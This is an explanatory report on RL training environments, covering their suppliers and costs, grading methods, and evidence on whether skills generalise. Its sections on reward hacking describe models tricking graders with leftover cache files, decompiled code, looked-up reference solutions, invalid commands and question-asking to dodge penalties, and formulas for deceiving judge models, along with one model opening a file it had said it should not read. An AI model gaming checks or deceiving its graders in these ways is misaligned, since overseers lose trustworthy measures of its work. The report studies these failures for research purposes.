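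Some suppliers are small startups that build only environments. Others, such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake, used to sell mainly human-labelled data, and their main advantage is finding many experts quickly. Developers also build environments themselves, which avoids paying a supplier's profit margin and keeps their training plans private. The makers of office software know their own products best, and some have formed partnerships with AI companies. Other companies try to keep AI agents out. Amazon has blocked most of them from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent.

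Finding experts is easier than checking their work. One supplier told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling up was the "number one bottleneck". Buyers worry that contractors will use a language model to write the tasks. A researcher at an AI company complained about buggy website copies that someone had generated with AI and never properly tested.

Quality is a problem in China too. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an investigation of the Chinese data trade, describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several layers of subcontractors until the people doing the work earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the items were carefully made and the rest were padding. Large buyers now test whether each supplier's data improves a model, and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't.

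The business grew quickly during 2026. Mercor reached $2 billion in annualised revenue in June, up from $1 billion the year before, according to Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced in Foody (2026), *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, that investors now valued the company at $20 billion. The same article says that the team at Deeptune, which Mercor acquired, had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. In China, Z Finance reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of real user behaviour (about $140 to $430, at roughly seven yuan to the dollar) and about 10,000 yuan for a complex job across several tools (about $1,400). These prices are similar to the American price of a task, although the products are not quite the same.

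Total spending on environments is harder to establish. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year and expects that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still be well below $1 billion. Wing VC has a stake in the market because it invested in the environment builder Bespoke Labs, as Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. Other published totals combine environments with older kinds of data. For example, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) repeats a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, but gives no separate figure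 for environments.

### From mathematics to office work

Developers started with mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. When Barber and Denain conducted their interviews, demand for mathematics tasks may have been shrinking. One supplier said these tasks were easy to create but improved a model's abilities outside mathematics less than other tasks did. Demand for coding was still high, and coding environments had begun to include the tools programmers use to discuss and assign work. The fastest growth was expected in office tasks such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides, which are valuable to businesses and often have results that a grader can measure.

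In TMTPost's October 2026 interview *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, a researcher at the data company Scale AI described the next stage. After mathematics, developers wanted to use RL in medicine and finance, where a correct answer can take many forms. They paid experts to write scoring rules that a weaker model could apply. Once companies had collected the easiest rules to get, demand moved toward environments in which a model has to do the work and a program can check the result, such as whether the model changed the right record in a database. The researcher named the spread of this training from coding to other office work as the main trend for 2026. The other guest, who helped create a benchmark of professional tasks, thought much of experts' judgement had still not been written down.

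Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone, each with tasks on which nobody has yet tested a model. Companies also do the same job differently, so an environment for processing insurance claims may have to include one insurer's rules, software and standards. Mercor has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such material, but work does vary in these ways, and covering the economy one job at a time would be a very large project.

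### Tasks that are neither impossible nor certain

Because GRPO needs both successes and failures, several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of including a success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Hard tasks therefore require more compute as well as more expert time.

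If the current model fails a task on every attempt, the task may be too hard for it, or it may be impossible because the prompt leaves out a necessary fact or the grader rejects correct answers. A second expert who hasn't seen the solution can check by attempting the task. If the expert succeeds, the task is worth keeping, because the model may learn to solve it after practising on easier ones. One interviewee suggested combining tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, and discarding each one when its rate reached about 70%.

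Tasks therefore stop being useful as models improve, but environments last longer. Kourabi and Patel note that a developer can buy a website copy once and reuse it for later models, and writing new tasks for an old copy of Excel is much cheaper for a supplier than building a new copy. The savings are smaller in coding, where each new task often needs its own repository.

### Replication training

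Mechanize, the environment company run by Barnett and colleagues, proposed replication training as a way to turn existing software into large numbers of tasks. A model receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write a new program that behaves identically. A grader runs both programs on the same inputs and checks whether the new program's outputs match the original's, so nobody has to decide what the correct outputs should be.

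They start by estimating how much practice DeepSeek-R1 had. If it trained on 600,000 mathematics problems that would each take a person five minutes, the full set would take a person 50,000 hours. That is about six years of continuous work, or 25 years at 2,000 working hours a year. R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. They expected a leading developer to use about 6 × 10²⁶ for pretraining, and using that much for reinforcement learning would be a 1,000-fold increase. If the number of attempts per task and the number of passes through the tasks stay the same, the model needs 1,000 times as much work to practise on, or about 6,000 years of continuous human work.

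Barnett and colleagues round this up to 10,000 years, which they compare with the human effort behind one major software product, such as Windows Server 2008. The estimate is rough. R1-Zero's training drew 32 problems in each of 10,400 steps, or about 333,000 draws, so 600,000 may be too high, and halving it would halve the estimate. Making four times as many attempts at each task would cut the estimate to a quarter. Neither change alters the basic conclusion that matching pretraining would take thousands of years' worth of tasks.

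Buying tasks one by one would be expensive. Six thousand years is about 53 million hours, so if the average task took a person 10 hours, a developer would need 5.3 million tasks. At $1,000 each, they would cost $5.3 billion. Replication training is attractive because somebody has already done most of the work. A program that took five years to write can provide five years' worth of practice, and the builder has to supply only the specification and the tests.

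Those tests still take considerable engineering effort, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge, because a grader that tries too few inputs will accept a program that fails on the rest. They also concede that programmers seldom need to copy existing software exactly, but they think the exercise would teach a model to follow long instructions precisely, notice its own mistakes and keep working on one job for the equivalent of months. However, a model given a specification does not have to decide what to build. They doubt that replication training will be the last step to automating all labour.

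MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI made with METR, an organisation that measures how long a job AI can complete, has since tested whether models can do such tasks. A model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, and hidden tests compare the two programs' outputs. The 25 programs include compression tools, interpreters for programming languages and software for biologists. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one of them, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the same job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks.

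The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 56%, but that no model solved the hardest tasks. Clark (2026) notes that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Stronger models have appeared since. Many replication tasks are therefore at a level of difficulty that RL can learn from. Practice on tasks this long is expensive, however, and sixteen attempts at the biology toolkit would cost about $4,000.

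Because the original programs are public, a model may have seen their code in pretraining and could earn the reward partly by recalling it. Epoch AI found that models failed on some programs they appeared to have memorised and succeeded on others they had not, so memorisation may have helped but doesn't explain most of the results. Training on replication tasks would carry the same risk of rewarding recall.

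### Environments generated by programs and models

Automation is furthest along in coding. According to Kourabi and Patel, SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, starts with 450,000 proposed changes to 30,000 public repositories. A program selects the changes that resolve a described problem and include tests. A language model then reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it. Finally, the tests are run, and a task is kept only if at least one test fails before the original fix, every failing test passes after it, and no other test breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the proposed changes.

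SWE-smith, another coding project, gets more tasks from each repository by damaging code that works. A language model adds subtle errors, or a program makes mechanical changes such as removing a loop. The project keeps a bug only if it breaks at least one existing test, and can combine several small bugs into a harder task. The undamaged code is the solution, so a model can create tasks that it can't yet solve. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes CLI-Gym, which applies the same idea to whole computer systems by having agents break them.

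Office tools often have no public code to start from, and the real services are poorly suited to training. Many have no interface for programs, and RL needs thousands of fast, repeatable attempts. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents a system that generates 1,000 environments from scratch, each made of code and a database. *EnvFactory* (2026) builds databases and working tools, tests them and repairs what fails. It used these environments to produce 1,622 examples for fine-tuning and 953 for RL. A real database gives the grader a definite record to check. A language model can also simulate the environment by generating each response, but its responses may omit a booking that the agent made ten steps earlier.

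Code that runs correctly can still be a poor copy of the software people use. *Terrarium* (2026) tries to prevent this by collecting web pages about a real app and recordings of agents using it, and turning them into a specification. A program then builds the copy and its tasks from that specification. *Agent-World* (2026) also gathers material from the web for its databases and tools, and generates tasks of increasing difficulty.

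Generating environments can cost far less than buying them. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four ways of having a language model turn existing command-line tasks into new ones. Each method used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments, or fewer than 30,000 tokens per environment. Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, each environment would cost little more than a dollar, while developers pay at least $200 for most of the tasks they buy.

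The founders of Mechanize argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) that it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars on a worse task when the computation to train on it costs much more. They assumed that an attempt would soon use 500,000 tokens, that tokens cost $15 per million, and that a model makes 64 attempts at each task. The computation for each task would then cost $480 in one training run and $2,400 over five. They predicted that within about a year companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task and turn away from generated ones.

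The estimate is probably too high. The $15 is a retail price that includes the seller's profit, and with R1-Zero's 16 attempts per task, the total for five runs falls to $600. The forecast also suits a company that sells handmade tasks. Most tasks still cost $2,000 or less in January 2026, and developers still use generated ones. Cursor relied on them more heavily for Composer 2.5 than before, and *Agent World Model* notes that DeepSeek created thousands of environments automatically for its V3.2 model. But the argument shows that the price of generating an environment matters less than whether a model learns as much from it as from a handmade one.

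*SPADE* (2026) cites three studies in which training on broad collections of checkable environments helped models generalise. In one of them, people had built the 400 environments by hand, so that result doesn't show that models can build equally good ones.

### Models that build their own environments

*SPADE* also trains the builder. One model designs environments as short Python programs, another learns to act in them, and RL improves both in the same run. The designer's reward is based on regret, the gap between the score an agent could achieve and its actual score. If the learner succeeds on 80% of attempts with a hint but only 10% without one, the gap is 70 points. The gap is zero if the environment is impossible, because the learner fails either way, or if the learner has already mastered it. This gives a language model something like the evenly matched opponent that a Go program gets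 from self-play.

In Go, however, the rules and what counts as a win are fixed. A designer that can write its own rules could earn a reward by building a door that opens only for an arbitrary password, because a hint would help the learner enormously. But the password would be useless anywhere else. The designer's score therefore has to include an outside test of whether the learner is getting better at work that people care about.

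If a better model also builds better environments, each generation could help train the next. The money saved on environments would buy little extra compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, and even a $1 billion bill for environments would be about 5% of that. Progress would speed up mainly if companies now lack good tasks for the compute they already have, as many of the people Barber and Denain interviewed believe.

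Models could soon relieve part of that shortage, since they already write code, install software and run tests faster than contractors. Scale-SWE, another system in the survey, has one agent build the environment, another write the tests and a third describe the problem. But *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for self-improving AI, warns that individual environments can't by themselves provide the amount, variety and reliability of experience that agents need.

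Models are most likely to build good training environments when something outside them determines the right answer, such as an undamaged code repository or a program to copy. They can then make many tasks without knowing the solutions. For a task about an insurance claim or a business plan, a model has to invent both the situation and the standard of success, and its mistakes about either become part of the training. Experts in these fields could correct the mistakes, but the supply of environments would again depend on how many of them a company can find and how well it checks their work.

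## Which tasks can be graded

RL makes a model better at whatever earns a high score, so an environment is only as useful as its grader. A high score on a formal proof is almost the same thing as real success, but a business plan can score well and still be bad. In that case, extra compute may make the model better at getting high scores without making its plans any better.

### From formal proofs to ten-year decisions

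A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a proof, but it can't check whether the theorem is worth proving or whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Still, if the developer sets the statement in advance, a model has almost no way to get the reward except by proving it.

Code tests check a program's behaviour only on the inputs they include, and reveal little about its design. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass a task's tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, say that heavy use of such tests leads models to focus on passing them instead of writing good code.

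A program can confirm that the sources cited in a research report exist and that the quoted figures match them. It is much harder to notice a missing source that would have changed the conclusion, and checking every statement can take longer than writing the report.

A grader can check a business strategy's arithmetic and whether it discusses costs and competitors, but not whether it would work, because that depends on how customers and rivals react. Even if a company carries out the strategy, luck affects the result, and nobody learns how the rejected strategies would have done.

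Decisions such as which line of research to fund for the next decade have the same problems, and their results also take too long to arrive. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each using scores from the latest attempts. If each set of scores took a year to arrive, the same training would take 10,400 years.

The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Preparation can make a task easier to verify. For example, a list of famous Dutch soccer players makes it easier to check answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", though answers that aren't on the list still take some work to check.

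### How training strengthens tricks

Suppose 10% of attempts at a coding task solve it, and another 5% only trick the grader, perhaps by finding the answer in a leftover file. The grader rewards 15% of attempts, and a third of those are tricks. GRPO gives every rewarded attempt the same advantage, here about +2.4, and every unrewarded attempt about −0.4, so training strengthens both the solution and the trick. If the ratio of solutions to tricks stays the same until every attempt is rewarded, the model will score 100% but solve the task only 67% of the time.

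This problem is worse on tasks that the model can't yet solve. If 5% of attempts still succeed through the trick, a group of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one such success, and no other attempt in the group earns a reward. GRPO gives a lone success in that group an advantage of about +3.9. Developers need hard tasks to keep a strong model learning, but on those tasks reward hacking can supply all of the reward.

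In the first example, a second check that catches four tricks in five would reduce tricks to 1 in 11 rewarded attempts. But the only tricks that training would then reinforce are those the check misses.

Cursor found Composer 2.5 using elaborate tricks during training. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. The model once found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Both tricks took skill, but they didn't exercise the ability Cursor wanted to train. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations".

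### How often models cheat

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 attempts that had passed tests of AI agents. Language models read the record of each attempt and confirmed a case of reward hacking only if they found a specific trick, evidence of intent and a connection to the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the rate rose steeply and then fell:

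| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with confirmed reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

In many of the cases, the model looked up the reference solution in the project's history. The comparison is rough because network access and other settings differed between models. A model that stops cheating on a task may also fail it, which removes the task from the count. This explains little of the fall in cheating from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, since Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

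The newest models' low cheating rates don't extend to other kinds of work. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents in ten categories, from mathematics to protein design. Most of the environments contain a clue that leads to an opportunity to cheat, such as a log that reveals where a colleague's answers are stored. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra never cheated in software engineering, which agrees with the audit, but its overall rate was 47%. Developers may have removed cheating from the kinds of work they checked most carefully.

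These rates come from situations designed to tempt a model, so they don't show how often it cheats in ordinary use. But they suggest that cheating has increased as models have become more capable. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than three newer models, and acted on fewer of those they found. Reminders to do honest work often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next command.

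Two other benchmarks provide evidence on whether RL causes reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained by RL alone. The 0% results show that a capable reasoning model doesn't necessarily reward hack. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed small models that learned to cheat during RL, then tested them on harder programming problems. On those problems, up to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats, so a trick learned in one environment can spread to others.

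### Scoring against a written rubric

Where no program can check an answer, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the sum of their weights. Experts can put much of their judgement into a rubric. Patel and AJ report that OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for health questions, and they think the method opens many fields to RL.

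*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on medical advice. The team trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps, with 64 questions per step and 8 answers to each. The model's coverage of each question's own rubric, the kind of score it had trained on, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

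The weighted sum explains part of this. In a rubric with 30 equal criteria, sending a patient to the emergency department earns the same one-thirtieth of the points as reminding them to drink water. The reminder is much easier to produce, so a model can make up for a missed emergency by adding general advice. The team therefore sorted the criteria into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. It also added conditions that void a group, such as delaying urgent care. Coverage rose to 35.0 and the physicians' score recovered to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model, rather than doctors, graded the answers against the physicians' criteria.

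*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries another remedy by scoring all the answers to a question on a random selection of its criteria, so the model can't rely on one template that satisfies the whole list.

### Models as judges

A good rubric still needs a judge that applies it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They measured exploitation as the share that all three rejected.

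In medicine, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria before training. But the panel rejected 39% of the judge's new credits early in training and 65% later, because RL had steered the model toward the judge's mistakes. A common mistake was to credit an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With the stronger judge, the panel rejected between 15% and 21% of new credits throughout training.

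A better judge doesn't help with faults that the rubric leaves out. After a model was trained with the stronger judge, models that judged by the rubric preferred its answers, but models that judged without the rubric preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise.

### Learned reward models

A learned reward model is a judge that outputs a score directly, without a rubric or written reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared such judges with judges that reason before scoring. They had GPT-OSS-120B score about 164,000 examples and treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller judges on those scores, then used the judges to train other models.

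Training with the direct-scoring judges followed a well-known pattern in which the judge's scores kept rising while the scores from GPT-OSS-120B started to fall, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. Training with a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters produced a model that GPT-OSS-120B rated very highly. The two kinds of trained judge had differed much less in accuracy on a fixed set of answers, so this accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable a judge will be during RL.

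Liu and colleagues read the highly rated answers and found that the model had learned a formula for deceiving judges. The formula worked on GPT-OSS-120B, the experiment's own standard of correctness, and the scores alone would not have revealed this. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where a model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reasoning judges also need a lot of computation, sometimes at least as much as the model they are training.

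### Rewards from real outcomes

It is harder for an agent to cheat when it is graded against real events than when it is graded by a judge. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to forecast 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market. The agent forecast each event at several dates before it was settled, and could search only the news published by each date. Training didn't have to wait for the outcomes because the events had already been settled.

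The reward came from the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and result for each possible outcome and adds the squares, so lower is better. A forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability it believes. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% gets an average score of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% gets 0.60. Ye and colleagues show that dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, can undermine this incentive, so they left that step out.

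On 230 later events, the agent's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, and its top choice was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. It began only slightly better than a forecast that gave every outcome the same probability, which would have scored 0.771. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a known failure of the method, in which long training pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%. This probably happens because each event has only one result, and a model that sees the event repeatedly can learn that result instead of the odds.

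Forecasts are also easier to grade than decisions. A forecast doesn't change the outcome, so graders can score every forecast of an event against the same result. But a company that chooses one strategy sees only the result of that strategy.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes how Cursor trains its Composer model with rewards based on users' reactions to the model's work. The company can release an updated model as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

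Reward hacking persisted when Cursor trained its model on interactions with real users. Cursor discarded attempts that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. User approval can also be a poor measure of quality. Patel and AJ attribute GPT-4o's tendency to flatter people partly to RL on user preferences.

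Most of Cursor's users react within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents work alone for longer, but clearer, because users will judge a finished result.

### One score for thousands of actions

Long tasks are hard to learn from even when the final score is right. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this problem, reports that an agent's attempt can involve more than 100 turns, each with its own reasoning and action, and between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens. All the turns in an attempt share one advantage, so a wrong command on the third turn receives the same penalty as dozens of correct ones after it.

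Suppose one good decision raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%. A developer would need roughly 5,000 attempts with the decision and 5,000 without it to distinguish that effect from luck. In one programming set-up that Zhang cites, attempts averaged 131,000 tokens, so the comparison would take about 1.3 billion tokens. Each training attempt provides evidence about many decisions, so these tokens can be shared across many comparisons, but small effects remain hard to detect.

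The most direct way to measure a decision's effect is to return to the moment before it, try several alternatives and compare the results. Zhang shows that this measurement is unbiased if the developer restores the whole environment and continues each attempt under the same conditions. A developer can do this with a container full of code, but not with a negotiation between two companies. A written record is no substitute, because the same record can fit both an action that helped and one that did harm.

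*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons that GRPO already makes. Its search agent summarises its work whenever the text grows too long, and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. The algorithm then matches similar turns across attempts at the same question. It gives extra credit to turns that only successful attempts cite and an extra penalty to turns that only failed ones cite. The comparison also limits how much the agent can gain by citing every turn.

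On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require long searches, the method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by 37.0 percentage points. It beat the best competing RL method by 8.5 points. This is encouraging, but the test has only 83 questions, so that lead amounts to about seven questions.

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the model reassess each step once it knows how the attempt ended. Compared with GRPO, this raised the success rate by 7.7% on a simulated shopping site and by 13.8% on simulated household tasks. Cursor's hints serve the same purpose by correcting a mistake at the point where it happened.

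All these methods add a judgement about which steps mattered, and if that judgement is mistaken, training can reinforce the wrong steps. Zhang lists very long tasks as an open problem. *AlphaBet* lets its agent keep notes from one forecast date to the next, but gives a useful note no credit for the later forecasts it improves.

### Would gradable skills be enough?

Some people expect skill in gradable fields to get AI most of the way to superintelligence. Mathematics and programming underlie much of science and engineering, and AI research is partly gradable too. Douglas gave the example of work to lower a model's prediction error. A system that excelled at such work might discover better ways to learn everything else. Patel and AJ describe a loop in which RL produces better reasoning models, which make better judges for the next round of RL. They suggest that RL could be the last new method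 needed before AGI.

The evidence on judges weakens the case for having each generation of models grade the next. Stronger judges made fewer mistakes, but an 8-billion-parameter model still learned to deceive much larger ones, and a better judge can't correct for what a rubric omits. Errors that all the models share could pass from one generation to another without lowering any score.

AI research also includes decisions that can't be graded quickly. A laboratory can test a small change to a training method in hours, but it may take years to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing. A lower prediction error also doesn't show that a model gives sound advice or behaves honestly when nobody checks its work.

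A system could therefore surpass people at mathematics, programming and much of the engineering behind AI with gradable skills alone. Superintelligence also requires excellence at strategy, judgement and other work that has no reliable score. Either the gradable skills would have to carry over to that work, or the system's own research would have to produce a way to learn without such scores.

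## Do skills learned in training environments carry over to new work?

Premise 4 of the argument is that skills carry over to work on which the system did not train. How likely that is depends on how new the work is. Take a model that has learned to fix bugs in Python programs. Its skill could carry over in four ways:

- To new tasks of the same type: it fixes a bug it has never seen, in another Python program.
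- To a new tool or interface: it fixes bugs through an unfamiliar code editor, with different commands and error messages.
- To a new field: it gets better at finding contradictions in a contract.
- To open-ended work with no set task: put in charge of a failing product, it works out whether bugs are the problem at all.

Superintelligence needs all four because it has to exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and much of that work begins before anyone has defined a task. If skills carry over poorly between fields, developers can still build environments for each field, at great expense. Building more environments doesn't solve the problem for open-ended work, because somebody has already chosen every task in an environment.

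### The case for variety

Barnett and colleagues expect RL in thousands of varied environments to produce skills that generalise, as training on varied text did for GPT-3. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar comparison with earlier models in Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of literary text and didn't generalise well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 began to generalise after training on a broad collection of web pages. Amodei remembers that when he gave a model of that period a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, a crude form of linear regression that it hadn't been taught.

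Amodei thinks RL is now broadening in the same way, from competition mathematics to code to many other tasks. Anthropic doesn't aim to teach every skill in an environment, just as pretraining doesn't show a model every possible sentence. He says models already show "substantial generalization" from tasks a program can check to tasks it can't. He remains unsure about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

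Amodei offered no measurements to support this, and his company sells the models. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, mostly agrees with him but adds that skills tend to work less well outside the tasks used to train them.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is much less impressed. He said in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models score so well on hard tests but disappoint in use. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises and brings back the first.

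Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because companies collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations.

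He suspects that companies also choose environments with tests in mind. Developers used all the text they could get for pretraining, but in RL they have to decide which environments to build, and a team that wants good scores at launch will naturally build ones that resemble the tests. Patel summarised this as researchers doing the real reward hacking. If models also generalise poorly, their scores will rise much faster than their usefulness.

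The story of the students shows that a score means less after heavy practice. To judge a model's general ability from a benchmark, one would have to know how much the model has practised for that kind of test, and the leading companies don't publish this. The story doesn't show that practice does any harm, because the second student's better career is due to a talent that student had before either of them started, which Sutskever calls the "it" factor.

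Sutskever also points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 10 hours. Evolution might explain this, since our ancestors needed sight and movement for millions of years. But it can't easily explain why people learn mathematics and programming so well, since both are recent. He concludes that people have a better way of learning than models do. Amodei accepts that models need far more examples than people do, but guesses that it won't matter, because pretraining gives models some of what evolution gave people. Sutskever also has a commercial interest, as his company is betting on a different approach. He presents his account as a possible explanation and cites no experiments.

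### From mathematics to other fields

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone and tested it on other subjects. They trained one copy by RL and fine-tuned another on a stronger model's solutions to the same problems:

| Test | Base model | After RL | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
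| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

RL on mathematics improved all of these scores, while imitation made the model worse at programming and following instructions. This is some of the best evidence for the hopeful view. The huge gain in planning is harder to interpret because both kinds of training produced it, which suggests that the base model had been failing for some simple reason, such as not giving its answer in the expected form.

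Another experiment shows how much answer format can affect a model's score. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 13% to 65%, although imitation alone had already brought it to 55%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model already formatted its answers correctly. Its score there rose only from 83% to 88%, and imitation alone didn't raise it at all. GSM8K left less room for improvement, but the gain in reasoning was probably closer to five points than to 52.

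Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, got much less encouraging results. They tested 18 openly available RL-trained models on 16 benchmarks and compared each with the model it was trained from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the fields each model was trained on and fell by an average of 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. Of two coding models trained with the same method, the one with 7 billion parameters lost 23 points outside programming, while the one with 14 billion gained 24.

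Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a different area, to get a cleaner comparison. Training on mathematics also helped with programming. Neither mathematics nor programming helped with a group of tests that included law, finance and medicine, and the model trained on programming got significantly worse at them. Training on questions from other subjects improved performance in mathematics.

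The two studies may disagree because they started from different models. Huan and colleagues used a base model, which can improve at almost everything by learning to think at length before it answers. Hu and colleagues used a model that had already learned this by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and its scores in other fields fell by 1.8 points after mathematics training. When Hu's team repeated the training with a Llama model that hadn't learned to think at length, its scores in other fields rose by 1.4 points. If this explanation is right, part of the transfer from mathematics is a one-time gain that the strongest models made long ago.

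### Which fields help one another

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six fields separately, then on all six together. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other fields. But they got meaningfully better at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output only when trained on those tasks directly.

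Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which covers mathematics, programming and science heavily. Practice in almost any field can then draw out skills the model partly learned in pretraining. That would weaken premise 4, because skills would carry over least to unfamiliar work, where a superintelligence would most need them.

Other experiments only partly support this. *When Domains Interact* (2026) also found that mathematics improved after training in any of four fields, while performance on logic and puzzles changed little after training in other fields. But in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised the average puzzle score from 9.07% to 24.08%, though it made the model worse at programming. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training a small model on games improved its algebra by 21.8%.

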